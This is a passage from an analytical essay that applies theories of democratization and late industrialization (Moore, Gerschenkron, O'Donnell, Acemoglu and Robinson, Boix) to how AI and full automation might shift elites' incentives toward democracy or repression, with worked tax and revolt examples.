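
Bernhard (2016), in *The Moore thesis*, points out that post-communist Europe also contradicts Moore's most famous sentence, that there can be no democracy without a bourgeoisie. Communist governments had abolished the capitalist class decades earlier, yet several of these countries became democracies after 1989. Bernhard explains the differences among post-communist countries by their earlier social development, alliances within the elite in the last years of communism, the strength of civil society and the influence of other countries.

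Alliances still mattered where there were no private owners. Szelenyi, Eyal and Townsley, in *The Theory of Post-Communist Managerialism*, argue that in Central Europe the technocrats joined with dissident intellectuals and defeated the ruling bureaucrats. In Russia both groups were weaker, and they compromised with the old rulers. These countries show that democracy can emerge where the state owns almost the whole economy, which is about as concentrated as ownership can get. But those states still needed workers. Strikes in Polish mines and shipyards in 1988 helped push the government into talks with the Solidarity union, and partly free elections followed in June 1989.

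### Technology firms as landlords

Gökhan Çınkara applied Moore directly to AI in TRENDS Research's *Digital Pathways* (2026). In the analogy, large technology firms are the landlords, data is their land, and users are serfs who produce data but do not own it. The office workers whom AI displaces are the peasants. The danger is a new version of the German alliance of iron and rye, in which the state protects technology firms from regulation and competition, and the firms help it watch citizens and censor its opponents. Çınkara hopes instead for a coalition of civic groups, unions and knowledge workers that wins public oversight of AI and a share of its profits.

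Like land, data is valuable and unequally owned, but it differs from land in ways that matter for politics. Only one person can farm a field at a time, while many firms can train models on the same web pages. Land also can't be moved, which is one reason landlords feared elected governments that might tax or seize it, whereas data is easy to copy to another country. The chips and data centers that run AI are more like land, because they are expensive and scarce, and a data center needs a site, a power supply and government permits.

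The comparison of users with serfs is weaker. Users can close their accounts, though this may be inconvenient, so technology firms do not need courts and police to keep them, as the Junkers did to keep serfs. That need was Moore's main link between the economy and the regime.

Treating displaced office workers as peasants causes a different problem. In Moore's account, the disappearance of the English peasantry helped democracy because it left landlords with nobody to repress. By that logic, the disappearance of office workers should help too. Çınkara draws the opposite conclusion by also treating them as the middle class on which democracy rests. The analogy can't treat them as both, because in Moore's theory losing the peasantry helps democracy and losing the middle class hurts it.

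Çınkara also warns of revolt, especially by unemployed, educated young people in countries such as India, Turkey and Brazil. Moore's peasant rebels could usually organize through their villages. Unemployed graduates are more scattered, but they have phones and live in cities, where protests are easier to organize. Çınkara cites a 2023 World Economic Forum forecast that 83 million jobs would be lost and 69 million created over five years as evidence of the coming job losses. The net loss was only about 2% of the jobs in the forecast. In 2025 the Forum forecast a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030, though neither forecast is much evidence about the effects of full automation.

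The alliance is the most useful part of the analogy, although the roles need changing. In the alliance of iron and rye, the German state brought together two wealthy groups, industrialists and landlords. Çınkara's analogy has only one wealthy group and the state. Technology firms would fit better as the industrialists, who accepted a government they did not control in return for protection and orders. The landlords would then have no counterpart, unless officials and generals took that role.

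Mazzuca (2010) divides research on regimes into work that starts from the development of capitalism, like Moore's, and work that starts from the formation of the state. Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) belongs to the second group. Downing argued that Prussia became an autocracy because its rulers overrode the local assemblies in the seventeenth century to pay for a large army. On that view, the war mattered more than the Junkers. By analogy, the main thing to watch in a partnership between AI firms and the state would be what the government wants the technology for.

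### Owners who need no workers

The remaining difficulty with the analogy is that AI owners may not share the landlords' motives. Albertus lists several reasons landlords might oppose democracy. They feared losing control of their workers, and a secret ballot would stop them from telling those workers how to vote. They also feared that a poor majority would tax or take their land. Full automation would remove the reasons that involve workers but leave the fear of taxes.

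By itself, the surviving claim about landlords implies that automation would make owners *less* hostile to democracy. They would resemble Moore's English sheep farmers more than his Junkers, and *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) makes a similar argument about farm machinery. But the landlord who bought a tractor lived in a country where most people still earned wages. If nobody earns wages, everyone without capital depends on the owners or on taxes the owners pay.

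A simple example illustrates how large those taxes could be. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and both pay a tax of 30% for public services. Workers keep 42 and owners keep 28. Now suppose machines take over all the work but national income stays the same. Owners receive the whole 100, and it takes a tax of 72% to pay for the same services and let everyone else spend as much as before. If income instead triples, the same 72 is only 24% of the total, less than the 30% owners paid before.

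So the owners' attitude to democracy may depend a good deal on how much richer automation makes the country, and on whether voters would settle for their old standard of living or, as they reasonably might, want a share of the growth. Because owners would be a small minority, they might also worry more about having no protection against higher taxes later than about the present tax rate.

Under partial automation, the older motive could survive in some places. A company that still needed many nurses, warehouse workers or electricians would gain from keeping their wages low and their unions weak, while a fully automated company would not. The two might then disagree about labor laws even if they agreed about taxes.

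The exchange at the center of the German alliance does not require workers either. Even in an economy with no employees, a government can offer a firm contracts and protection from competitors, and the firm can offer surveillance and political support in return. But Junkers and industrialists stayed together partly because they both feared organized labor. AI firms and officials would need some other common interest, such as avoiding regulation or keeping ahead of a foreign rival. They would also have to stop other wealthy groups from appealing to voters against them. Banks, manufacturers and smaller AI firms might object to the state protecting a few companies, just as English manufacturers objected to the landlords' tariff on grain. But the English manufacturers could appeal to a Parliament that could repeal the tariff. If AI firms and officials already controlled elections or the police,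 their rivals would gain little from winning over the public.

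## Late industrialization and the strong state

Germany and Japan had different kinds of landlords from England's, and they also industrialized later. English cotton manufacturers had no foreign mills to catch up with, but the German and Japanese governments could see how far behind they were and feared stronger countries. Moore called the result "revolution from above". Other researchers have asked whether industrializing late in itself requires a powerful state. If it does, countries that are behind in AI could face similar pressure to strengthen the state.

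### Why latecomers needed banks and governments

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the best-known argument that latecomers industrialize differently. Fishlow (2003), in *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*, traces it to a 25-page essay from 1951. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a backward country would industrialize faster and with different institutions because it was backward. Marx had written that an advanced industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron thought this was only half true, since Germany followed England in a broad sense but not in the speed or institutions of its industrialization.

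The main reason was the size of the first investments. Early English mills were small enough for their owners to expand out of profits. By the time Germany industrialized, the most advanced technology was in steelworks, mines and railways, which cost far more than one family could save. A latecomer could grow quickly by copying the newest methods, but only if somebody could raise the money. In Germany large banks did this, lending to companies for long periods and sitting on their boards. Russia was poorer, and Gerschenkron thought that business there was too dishonest for banks to attract enough savings. The government raised the money through taxes instead, many of them on peasants, and spent it on railways and on orders for Russian steel. He also thought the state's role shrank as Russia caught up. In the years before the First World War, Russian banks took over much of the financing.

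*Financing Late Industrialisation* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) tests part of this argument with data on individual factories in the Russian Empire. It uses the distance between factories and banks to estimate the effect of access to the State Bank. Factories with better access grew faster in revenue, mechanization and productivity, and the State Bank's credit mattered more where there were few commercial banks.

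This is good evidence that public money can make up for missing private finance, but not that late industrialization leads to dictatorship. The tsars had been autocrats for centuries before the State Bank opened in 1860. Gerschenkron's theory is also about who pays for industry, not who governs. Sweden, too, industrialized late with the help of large banks, and it became a democracy.

### Textiles, steel and cars

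In *The political consequences of the product cycle* (1979), the political scientist James Kurth tried to connect the financing of industry to the type of regime. He looked at the industries that had successively led the economies of Europe and the United States and asked what each needed from the state.

Textile production industrialized first and required little capital. Family firms reinvested their earnings and did not need long-term loans from banks or the government. Their owners wanted to get rid of internal tariffs and guild monopolies, so they needed a voice in national politics, but they did not want to give their workers one. A strong parliament elected by property owners therefore suited them best. Textile manufacturers were a major force in the revolutions of 1830 in France and Belgium, and in the liberal regimes that followed.

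Steelmaking cost much more, so steelmakers depended on banks and governments. Once a country had built its main railways, its steelmakers needed new customers, which they found in foreign railways and in navies. Kurth connects the steel industry to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and to Hitler's rise to power. He connects the car industry to the stability of Western democracies after 1945. Carmakers need millions of customers who can afford a car, and Kurth observed that in the 1970s they favored government policies to keep demand high.

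Kurth did not claim that industry fully explains any of these events, and Prussia is a good reason for caution. Its textile industry grew rapidly in the 1840s and 1850s, but the king and the landed nobility had kept their power through the Napoleonic Wars, and the manufacturers were too weak to impose a liberal state. The political effects of the same industry therefore depended on who already held power. A large car industry does not reliably predict the type of regime either, since Brazil and South Korea both built one under military rulers.

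### Military rule in South America

The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell applied a similar idea to Latin America. The region had industrialized late, and by the 1960s some of its most advanced economies were falling under military rule. *Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism Revisited*, by Remmer and Merkx, summarizes O'Donnell's 1973 book as arguing that economic modernization in a late-developing country is more likely to lead to authoritarianism than to democracy.

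O'Donnell thought the trouble began when the easy part of industrialization ended. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had started by putting tariffs on imported consumer goods and making their own. Manufacturers could tolerate rising wages because they needed customers, and politicians such as Juan Perón built coalitions that included both manufacturers and unions. Once local factories had met domestic demand for consumer goods, further growth required making steel, chemicals and machinery at home too. That took large, long-term investments, often from foreign companies, which wanted low wages and predictable policies. Unions and their allies resisted. Army officers and civilian technocrats concluded that they could restore order and growth only by shutting workers out of politics.

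He called the resulting regimes bureaucratic-authoritarian. David Collier's *Bureaucratic Authoritarianism* (2001) applies the term to Brazil (1964–1985), Argentina (1966–1973 and 1976–1983), Chile (1973–1990), and Uruguay (from 1973). The armed forces governed these countries as an institution, with no general in sole charge. The Social Science Research Council's *Industrialization and Authoritarianism in Latin America* describes their approach as technocratic.

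The theory fitted the timing of the first two coups but fitted the economics less well. In 1979 Collier edited a book of essays that tested it, later published in Spanish as *El nuevo autoritarismo en América Latina* (Collier 1985). One contributor, the Brazilian economist José Serra, pointed out that Brazil had already built much of its heavy industry in the 1950s, under elected governments. Contrary to the theory, Chile's generals cut tariffs steeply, and many manufacturers went out of business. Venezuela built state-owned steel and aluminum plants in the 1970s and remained a democracy, although it had oil money to pay for them. In *Industrial Modernization and Political Change*, Collier argued that O'Donnell's explanation needed significant changes and that researchers should drop the broad category of bureaucratic authoritarianism.

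O'Donnell later drew a distinction that may be more useful than his original theory. In his *Reply to Remmer and Merkx*, he wrote that elites in the 1960s feared communism but did not expect capitalism to fall at any moment, whereas in the 1970s they did. Chile's elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, had taken over the copper mines and many factories before the army overthrew him. On this view, the coups depended more on how much the owners feared losing than on which goods the country was ready to make. Like the landlords' fear of taxes, this fear could outlast any need for cheap labor.

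### South Korea, Taiwan and how such regimes ended

The political scientist Stephan Haggard found the link between late industrialization and authoritarian rule plausible in East Asia but weak in Latin America. South Korea's Park Chung-hee, a general who took power in 1961, controlled the banks, directed cheap loans to companies that met export targets, and kept unions weak. From 1973 his government pushed those companies into steel, ships and chemicals. Taiwan's ruling party also steered investment while governing under martial law.

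Authoritarian governments managed industrialization in both countries, but its success did not keep them in power, and both countries became democracies. In June 1987, huge protests forced South Korea's government to accept a direct presidential election, which took place that December. Taiwan ended martial law the same year and first elected its president directly in 1996.

In *Economic Development and Democracy*, Treisman (2019) describes fascist and bureaucratic-authoritarian regimes as rare and temporary deviations from a common path toward democracy. Germany, Japan, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay have all been democracies for decades. According to Treisman, the only countries that have ever had incomes above about $25,000 per person are developed democracies, dictatorships with huge oil revenues, and Singapore.

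How reassuring this is depends on why the regimes ended. Treisman notes that military defeat was the immediate cause in Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and Argentina, and the same is true of imperial Japan. Without those defeats, the dictatorships might have lasted much longer. Brazil's "temporary" dictatorship lasted 21 years, long enough for a ruler with advanced AI to build tools of control that earlier generals lacked.

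South Korea is more informative because it democratized without being defeated in a war. Students led the protests of June 1987, and many office workers joined them. The government gave way before the country's largest wave of strikes, which came in July and August, so it was not responding to a halt in production. It also had other reasons to avoid a massacre, including the 1988 Seoul Olympics. The case is mildly encouraging for people who would be unable to strike in an automated economy. But many of the protesters were students and professionals whom the growing industrial economy had trained and hired, and the government knew that factory workers could strike next.

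### Do late industrializers become less democratic?

A handful of countries is too few to show whether timing matters in general. In *The Timing of Industrialization Across Countries*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2013) studied 149 countries and dated industrialization to the year in which industry came to employ more people than agriculture. If this happened more than once in a country, they used the latest year. By 2005, 67 of the countries had industrialized and 82 had not.

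| Country | Year industry overtook agriculture |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1801 |
| Germany | 1896 |
| United States | 1911 |
| France | 1950 |
| Japan | 1962 |
| Taiwan | 1979 |
| South Korea | 1984 |
| Brazil | 2005 |

Later industrializers generally made the transition faster, as Gerschenkron argued, but they were not clearly less democratic when they made it. Across 56 countries, the correlation between the year of transition and the level of democracy in that year was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Most countries were close to either full democracy or full autocracy when they made the transition. Bentzen and coauthors also compared the level of democracy in 38 countries ten years before and ten years after the transition. Half showed no change, and only three had become less democratic.

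These results count against a simple rule that late industrialization brings dictatorship, but the dates are a poor match for the cases that inspired the idea. Japan's date is 1962, when it had been a democracy for more than a decade, so the measure misses the militarist government of the 1930s. Argentina's date is 1954, so the comparison ends in 1964, two years before the 1966 coup. Brazil reached the threshold long after its generals had left power, and mainly because farm jobs kept disappearing.

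Even where a strong state and rapid industrial growth appear together, the strong state may have caused the growth, rather than the reverse. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, argue that dictators have more reason to promote industry and more power to do it. Dictators depend on a small circle of supporters, whom they can reward with cheap loans, tariffs and contracts. They worry more about wars and uprisings, so they want steel, weapons and railways that can carry troops. They can also take land for factories and suppress the people who object.

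To test this, they used data on most of the world's countries, with some measures going back to the early nineteenth century. They added up each country's past democracy scores, weighting recent years slightly more, and compared the total with the country's industrial output five years later. Because they looked at changes within countries, lasting differences between countries, such as coal deposits, could not explain the results.

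The estimated effects are large. Suppose that two similar countries have always been harsh dictatorships, and one becomes about as democratic as present-day Taiwan. Fifteen years later, the country that remained a dictatorship would carry about 49% more railway freight, and manufacturing's share of its economy would be about three percentage points higher. The result for iron and steel was weaker, and the one for railways mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much freight each country had carried before. The results for energy use and manufacturing held up better. The researchers do not conclude that dictatorships grow faster overall, and they found that democracies had higher wages and public spending.

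So a researcher who finds steel mills in dictatorships cannot assume that building them required a dictator, because dictators may simply have wanted them more than elected leaders did. State investment is also compatible with elections. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, reports that state-owned companies made about 23% of all investment in non-communist dictatorships in the early 1970s, compared with about 14% in democracies. But most of those democracies were rich, and in India, a poor democracy, the share was 34%.

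### Chips, power and data centers

The most advanced AI has some of the features that Gerschenkron associated with a strong state. Its developers need vast numbers of specialized chips, buildings to house them and enough electricity to run them. In January 2025 Microsoft said it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in one fiscal year. India's national AI program, which the government approved in March 2024, had a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years.

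In the United States, private companies have paid for most of this, largely out of profits from their other businesses but also by borrowing. The scale resembles that of the steel industry, but the financing is closer to that of Kurth's textile families. Few other countries have companies that could do the same, so governments have stepped in. China set up a third state fund for its chip industry in 2024, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In 2025 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain. The same year, South Korea announced a fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, for AI, chips and other advanced industries, with about half the money to come from private investors.

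This looks much like what Gerschenkron described, but the latecomers are different countries. Almost every country except the United States and China is behind in frontier AI, including France, Japan and South Korea. Those three are established democracies with large banks and stock markets. They may centralize some decisions, for example by letting ministers approve power lines over local objections, but voters can still remove the ministers. South Korea, once ruled by generals, is now spending public money on AI under an elected government.

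Latecomers in AI can also rely on infrastructure in other countries, which tsarist Russia could not do with railways. Their companies can use data centers abroad, or download some capable models and run them on much smaller systems. A government that wants only the economic benefits may therefore not need to build everything itself. It has more reason to do so if it fears that a foreign supplier could cut it off, and American export controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022, gave China that reason. Military rivalry may thus do more than the cost of computing to bring back state-led growth, and it would affect governments of every kind similarly.

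Dictatorships could have an advantage in such a race, for the reasons that Gerring and his coauthors give. Data centers need land, water and a lot of electricity, and a dictator can overrule neighbors who object. That would help existing dictatorships catch up, but it would not by itself turn democracies into dictatorships. A democratic government that was losing might still be tempted to copy some of its rival's methods.

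The larger difference is that state investment in AI may create far fewer lasting jobs than state investment in industry did. South Korea's steelworks, shipyards and electronics plants needed workers, managers and engineers, so a dictatorship that wanted industry had to educate and employ people who might later oppose it. A large data center takes many people to build but usually only a few hundred, at most, to run. If AI also does the work in the rest of the economy, a government could catch up with richer countries without creating a new working class or middle class. South Korea's experience would then be a poor guide to how long that government would stay in power.

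Kurth's account of the car industry supports the same conclusion. Carmakers wanted well-paid customers, and the industry employed some of those customers itself. Under full automation, firms that sold to consumers might still lobby for generous payments to people without wages, but firms that sold mainly to the state or to one another would have little reason to do so.

### Countries that lose their factories

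Many poorer countries face the opposite problem. They may never get the factories that made catching up possible.

If production returns to rich countries, as Boix expects, the effect on middle-income countries will depend on the cost of machines and new technology. If these remain expensive, middle-income countries could become poorer. Countries that never industrialized could remain dependent on raw materials and tourism. But if AI makes machines as cheap as mobile phones became, even poor countries might be able to manufacture more for their own people, although most of the gains would go to whoever owned the machines.

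Boix thinks the political risk is greater in poorer countries because their governments have less money and fewer capable officials to help people who lose their jobs. Existing democracies there could become more fragile, and new ones less likely to emerge. A dictator whose inner circle was doing well would also have little reason to fix the problem, since voters could not punish inaction at an election.

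Manufacturing was already becoming a harder route to wealth before modern AI. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, used data on 42 countries from about 1950 to 2012 to estimate how the share of workers in manufacturing rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Before 1990, the share typically peaked at 21.5%, when income per person was about $12,000 in 1990 dollars. After 1990, it peaked at 18.9%, at an income of about $4,400, roughly a third of the earlier level. Latin America did worst, while Asia largely escaped the trend.

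Rodrik's explanation does not require any factory to move. In a rich country with a large home market, better machines can reduce factory jobs directly, because people do not buy enough extra goods to make up for the labor saved. A small developing country has to accept world prices, and in Rodrik's model its share of workers in manufacturing grows only if

*p* + *m* − *n* > 0,

where *p* is the change in the world price of manufactured goods relative to other goods, *m* is productivity growth in the country's factories, and *n* is productivity growth in the rest of its economy. Suppose that factory productivity grows by 4% a year and productivity elsewhere by 1%, but automation abroad lowers the relative price of manufactured goods by 5%. The sum is −2%, so workers leave manufacturing even though the factories are improving faster than the rest of the economy. AI could do this to a country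 such as Ethiopia without a single company bringing its production home.

So far, there is weaker evidence that production is returning to rich countries, as Boix expects. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the late 2010s, but announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of their technology at its suppliers in Asia. In 2024, more than half of the world's new industrial robots went to China. Companies seem to install robots where there are already suppliers and engineers, often in Asia. That could change as robots become more capable. But even if production doesn't return to rich countries, a poor country might still lose its chance to industrialize because of automated factories in China.

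The decline Rodrik found may not be permanent either. Hagen Kruse and colleagues used data on 51 countries up to 2018 and found that manufacturing's share of jobs had started to rise again in much of sub-Saharan Africa. But most of the new jobs were in small, informal firms, which matters for Rodrik's political argument.

Rodrik thinks factories helped democracy because they made it easier to strike bargains. A union or labor party could state what workers wanted and promise that they would keep a deal. Street vendors, drivers and people in tiny workshops are harder to organize. Politicians can buy off some of them or turn ethnic groups against each other, and nobody can negotiate with the rich on behalf of the poor as a whole. Rodrik calls these ideas hypotheses.

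Some evidence goes against them. Rodrik acknowledges that more developing countries were formally democratic in 2015 than ever before, although he considers many of them illiberal. In 1999 Indonesia held its first free elections in more than forty years, and India has held competitive elections for most of its independent history, yet Bentzen and coauthors count neither country as industrialized by 2005. So a country can become a democracy without a large industrial workforce, and sometimes remain one for decades.

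Services are the other possible route to wealth. Rodrik doubted that they could replace factories, because software and finance need highly educated people, while most other services do not raise productivity quickly or cannot be exported. Call centers and clerical work were partial exceptions, since they brought foreign income to countries such as the Philippines and employed far more people than software did. But AI could do this work without robots, so some countries could lose these jobs well before automation reaches their remaining factories.

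## Models of when elites share power

Rulers who face unrest can pay people off, use force against them or give them a share of power. Bismarck gave German workers social insurance, the tsar sent soldiers, and Sweden's Conservatives conceded wider voting rights. Historians can explain each decision in hindsight, but applying these cases to AI requires some idea of which conditions led to each choice. Formal models help by reducing a society to a few groups with simple aims and showing how each group's best choice changes with the conditions.

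### Why promises are not enough

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known of these models in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In it, a small, rich elite governs a large, poorer majority. Under majority rule the citizens would tax the elite and share out the money, so they want democracy and the elite does not. The citizens have no vote, but at times they can threaten the elite with strikes, riots or revolution. Such threats rarely last, because it may take a war, a bad harvest or a depression to bring enough people out at once, and strikers cannot go without pay forever.

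An elite threatened with revolt would rather promise redistribution than give up power, because it can stop paying later. But the citizens know that nothing will force the elite to keep its promise once the threat has passed, so they may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because the people who benefit from redistribution then control the policy.

An elite could also take back the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is harder than breaking a promise. After Britain extended the vote in 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals set up clubs and networks of organizers across the country to win over the new voters. These organizations would have been useless without elections, so their members had a reason to defend elections, and they were already organized to do so.

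*Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, Acemoglu's (2024) MIT course, uses a version of the model in which the outcome depends on how often the threat of revolution returns. If the threat returns often, the elite has to keep redistributing income, so citizens can believe its promises and the elite can stay in power. If the threat is rare, citizens have little reason to believe those promises, and the elite has to choose between democracy and force. A permanently strong labor movement might therefore get generous benefits without the vote, while people with one brief opportunity to threaten the elite should hold out for political rights. Workers who expected AI to end their power to strike within a few years would have reason to do the same, and owners would have reason to stall.

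### A worked example

Suppose ten people have a total income of 100, and one of them is the elite. The elite's share of the population, δ, is then 0.1. Let θ be its share of income. If θ is 0.4, the elite has 40 and each of the other nine has 6.67.

In a democracy the government taxes everyone at the same rate, τ, and pays out the proceeds equally. Taxation also wastes some income, because people work less or hide their money. Assume that the waste is τ²/2 of national income, so that it grows quickly as the rate rises. Poorer voters will raise the tax until one more point would cost them as much as it brought in, which happens at

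τ = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ).

With θ at 0.4, the rate is one third. The tax raises 33.3 and wastes 5.6, which leaves 2.78 for each person. The elite pays 13.3, gets 2.78 back and ends up with 29.4 instead of 40. In general, it loses the fraction

τ − (δ/θ)(τ − τ²/2)

of its income, which here is about 26%. If θ rises to 0.8, voters choose a much higher tax and the elite loses about 72%.

| Elite's share of income | Tax rate voters choose | Elite's loss under democracy |
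|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 26% |
| 60% | 56% | 49% |
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 95% |

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds and takes everything from the elite, but destroys part of the economy. Citizens therefore gain from revolting when the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolution would destroy. If a revolution would destroy 60% of income, it would leave 40% for the nine citizens, or 4.44% each. When the elite has 40% of income, the citizens already have 6.67% each and don't revolt. When the elite has 80%, they have only 2.22% each and revolt.

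The elite could try to prevent a revolution by promising the 78% tax, which would raise each citizen's income to 5.25. But if the citizens see only an even chance that the elite will keep its promise, the offer is worth 3.73 to them, less than they would get by revolting. They would accept it only if they put the chance at 73% or more. Democracy prevents the revolution because it guarantees them 5.25.

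The elite can also choose repression. In the simplest version of the model, repression always works but costs everyone the same fraction of their income, and the elite prefers it to democracy if it would lose less of its income that way. An elite with 80% of all income would give up as much as 72% of its own income to avoid democracy, while an elite with 40% would give up no more than 26%.

Democracy is thus most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality. In very equal societies the citizens have little to gain from revolt, and in very unequal ones the elite would rather fight than share power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest Singapore as an example of the first case and apartheid South Africa as an example of the second. Neither is a clean test, because Singapore's government has used lawsuits and press controls against its opponents, and South Africa became a democracy in 1994 while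 still extremely unequal.

### What automation would change

If a small group owns the machines, automation will raise its share of income. With full automation and an elite that owns everything, voters would choose a tax of 100%, even though it would waste half of national income, and the elite would lose 95% of its income. The citizens would gain from a revolt if it left anything at all to share out. They would also be harder to buy off, because in the example they would need to be 89% sure that the elite would keep its promise.

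Automation therefore gives the citizens more reason to revolt and the elite more reason to resist. The outcome depends on the cost of repression. If repression costs half the elite's income, the elite prefers repression to democracy once its share of national income passes about 61%. If AI cuts that cost to a tenth of the elite's income, the threshold falls to about 24%.

There are good reasons to expect such a fall. Jailing or shooting workers reduces production today, but it would not in a fully automated economy. Human soldiers can also change sides, as they did in Petrograd in 1917 and in Romania in 1989, when the army joined the protesters against Nicolae Ceaușescu. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove that risk, and AI surveillance could find the organizers before a crowd formed. If revolt became hopeless, the elite in the model would keep both its power and its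 money without needing to repress anyone.

The example probably exaggerates how much the elite would lose to voters. It assumes that voters always choose the tax that maximizes their own income, so the percentages stay the same however rich the country becomes. Real voters often take less. Acemoglu reports that his research with Robinson, Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo found that democracies collect more tax than other regimes but reduce inequality little, if at all. One possible reason is that the middle class gets much of the benefit. If voters demand less than the model predicts, the elite has less reason to use force.

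The same reasoning applies to countries that are already democracies. The elite there can weigh what it loses to taxes against the difficulty and damage of a coup. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) argues that very unequal countries may swing between regimes for this reason. A coup against an old democracy is likely to be difficult, because parties, courts and officials all stand to lose from it. Automation would raise the elite's gain from a coup, but it would make a coup easier only if machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

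### Fear and reform in Britain

Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 is the best-studied test of the theory. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. That August, farm laborers in Kent began the Swing riots. They burned haystacks and extorted money from farmers. They also destroyed threshing machines, according to an early draft of Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the threat of revolution*. In November the new prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His bill survived a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. He then called an election, fought mainly over reform, and his side won a solid majority.

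Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolution helped the reformers win the 1831 election. They counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the reformers' share of seats in 1831 with their share in 1830, before most of the riots. The reformers gained more where there had been more riots nearby. Those places might have been turning toward reform anyway, so Aidt and Franck also used the fact that the riots spread by road from the village of Sevenoaks. Travel time from Sevenoaks predicts how many riots a place had, but should not otherwise affect how much its support for reform changed. Depending on the method, the riots explain between half and all of the reformers' gain.

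Fear seems to have mattered less in Parliament itself. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* studies the vote that the bill survived by a majority of one. Rural riots had no clear effect on how members voted, urban violence had some effect, and petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Some members also supported reform because their own counties would gain seats.

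The outcome only partly fits the theory. The farm laborers who rioted did not get the vote, and the government transported many of them to Australia. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by including more people with property. In effect, the elite repressed the poor and shared power with the middle class. A three-class version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model allows for this, but the outcome is a much less hopeful precedent for people without property.

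The laborers' case is still relevant to AI because machines were already replacing them. The laborers frightened voters without striking, so the threat did not depend on anyone needing their labor. But it did depend on weak policing, since rural England had no professional police and magistrates struggled to recruit farmers and tradesmen as special constables. A government with automated police would not need those recruits.

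Researchers disagree about how often fear of revolt has led to democracy. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also triggered reforms elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Von Knebel doubts that fear was the main cause, partly because countries where more citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat. The Swing rioters did most of their damage with fire and hammers, and a revolt can be expensive to put down even if it has no chance of winning.

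Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found distributive conflict, meaning pressure on the elite from poorer groups with economic demands, in just over half of them. Many of these transitions took place in very unequal countries, where the theory implies that elites should have chosen repression. Such conflict caused fewer than a third of democratic breakdowns. The mechanism is therefore real but far from universal. Many countries became democracies because the elite split or foreign governments applied pressure, and neither of these requires workers who can threaten to revolt.

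### Income, equality and mobile wealth

Boix starts from a similar conflict over taxes, but adds two conditions under which the rich might tolerate majority rule. One is economic growth, because an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, which gives them less reason to fight over it. The other is capital mobility, the ease with which owners can move wealth out of a government's reach. If voters know that high taxes would drive wealth abroad, they will keep taxes lower, and the rich will have less to fear from majority rule.

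Boix's 2021 table sets out the expected effects of AI.

| | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in advanced economies | Higher | Higher |
| Average income in less developed countries | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or lower |
| Income inequality | High | Extreme if capital is expensive |
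| Mobility of assets | Higher | Much higher |

In rich countries, higher incomes and more mobile wealth would help democracy, while greater inequality would harm it. Boix's optimism about these countries rests partly on work by Pablo Beramendi and colleagues, who found that high development cancels the damage that inequality does to democratic stability. But that research covers countries since 1900, all of which needed workers, and no small group in any of them came close to receiving almost all income.

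Mobility also helps less than it seems to, because the more easily owners can leave, the less a democratic government can do for people who have no wages. Suppose the owners in the earlier example would leave if the tax rate rose above 25%. An elite with 80% of income would lose only 22% of it under democracy, instead of 72%, so it would have much less reason to use force. But each citizen would get only 3.85, instead of 5.25. If a revolution could still give each citizen 4.44, democracy would no longer be enough to prevent one, though owners might also flee a revolution, which would leave less to seize.

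### Can the owners of AI move their wealth?

Boix expects AI wealth to be mobile because people can use digital know-how almost anywhere. Von Knebel suggests the opposite, comparing AI wealth to oil, which stays in the ground however high the taxes are. But Von Knebel acknowledges a debate over whether data and computing power resemble oil.

A trained AI model is a file, and its owner can copy it to another country within hours. Chips are harder to move but fit on a plane, and smugglers have taken restricted ones into China. Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost of a data center. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. The building and the power connection cannot move, and it can take years to find another site with enough electricity.

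Chips also go out of date within several years. An owner who dislikes a new tax can keep running the old data center and put the next generation of chips in another country. A government could therefore tax existing data centers heavily for a while, but if it continued for a decade it might lose most of the industry. An oil company cannot move in this way, because it cannot drill for the same oil somewhere else. Over a decade, Boix's view of AI assets seems more accurate than the comparison with oil.

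But governments can make wealth less mobile. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips for security reasons, and a government could use similar powers to stop owners from taking their chips abroad. Besides AI models and chips, a fully automated economy would include mines, farms, power stations and factories, which would be about as hard to move as they are now. Boix's forecast that full automation would make wealth much more mobile therefore looks too strong.

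### Can elections correct rising inequality?

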